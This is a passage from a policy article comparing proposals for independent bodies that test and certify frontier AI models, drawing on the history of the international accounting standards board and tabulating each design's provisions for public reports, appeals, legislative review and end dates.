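Developers would promise several years of money and access, including access to internal models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This would have closed the gap in METR's pilot, in which a company could read its private report and then leave. But the promise would cover only the developers that made it, and the article does not say what would happen to one that refused. Hassabis's plan would eventually put pressure on such developers by making tests a condition of release.

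The three also urge caution about the tests. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, and a certificate for a model on one day gives little assurance about the model after an update. They would instead have the body certify a developer's procedures and monitoring, and state that its early judgments are provisional. Allied governments and public interest groups would have reserved seats.

### The accounting board as a model

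Gadinis starts with what the companies already do. Microsoft, for example, has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive AI use since 2019, and after one review it refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. No independent person checks that such reviews happened as described. Gadinis writes that California has registered the inspectors but that they have no written standard to inspect against.

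He proposes to copy the way international accounting got its standards. In 1973 the profession's own organizations set up a committee in London, which they ran like a club for a quarter of a century. The SEC would not recognize the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 the accountants made the board that writes the standards independent of the industry that paid for it. Board members now worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained the power to veto appointments to the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

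For AI, this arrangement would limit a president's influence without removing public control. An administration could press its own regulator to oppose a candidate, but it could not rewrite a test that made a favored company look bad. Only public officials hold the veto, whereas Thomas would also give one to the industry's governors. Governments can also refuse the standards. The United States has never adopted the international ones and relies on a similar board of its own.

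The comparison is weaker for confidential data. Accounting rules govern documents that companies publish, so investors and journalists can notice when the figures make no sense. Even if an AI standards board wrote an excellent rule on testing for cyberattack skills, outsiders would not see the results. If developers chose and paid the auditors who apply the rule, the auditors would also have reason to be lenient, as in Gujarat, however independent the board was.

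### What outsiders would gain

Most of these designs describe in detail how the body, its supervisor and the developers would deal with one another, but include much less about everyone else. The table leaves out the Treasury plan, whose details are still undecided.

| | Thomas's SRO | Hassabis's body | Nguyen and colleagues | California's laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Developers might have to publish safety protocols | Developers encouraged to publish descriptions of their models | Unclassified ratings | Verification organizations report yearly to the state |
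| Records requests | Only for copies the supervisor holds | None reported | None proposed | Only for copies the state holds |
| Review by legislators | None after the founding law | None reported | None proposed | Yearly reports to the Legislature |
| Inspection of the body itself | By the supervisor | Federal oversight, without details | None proposed | By the state agency that regulates the organizations |
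| Appeal | For developers | None reported | None proposed | None in the law's summary |
| End date | None | None reported | None proposed | None in the law's summary |

None of the four lets outsiders appeal, sets an end date, or gives the public a right to see the private body's own files. Only California's provides for regular reports to elected legislators.

These gaps would matter for the model that can break into a power grid. Under Thomas's design, an examiner who found the danger could stop the release, and a developer that disagreed could take the dispute to federal court. If the examiner missed the danger or played it down, the grid's operator would have no one to appeal to and would probably not know there was anything to appeal. Congress could give the operator standing to ask the supervisor for a second test, and could limit such requests to people who would bear the damage so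 that rivals could not use them to delay one another.

Custodians could report serious findings to legislators in closed session with little loss of secrecy. Opening the files to the public is harder, but a jailbreak report is much less dangerous once the developer has fixed the flaw. A law could require the custodian to release the files after a fixed period unless it persuaded an outside reviewer that the details were still harmful.

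Kruck found that officials who rely on a private body for years lose the ability to replace it. An end date on the body's recognition would address this problem. The first draft of SB 813 came close to setting one, since designations expired after three years unless the attorney general renewed them. Developers might welcome expiry because they could lobby for the whole system to lapse. Congress could prevent that by letting only the private body's recognition expire. Developers would still have to submit models for testing, and the supervising agency would run the tests until it recognized a successor.
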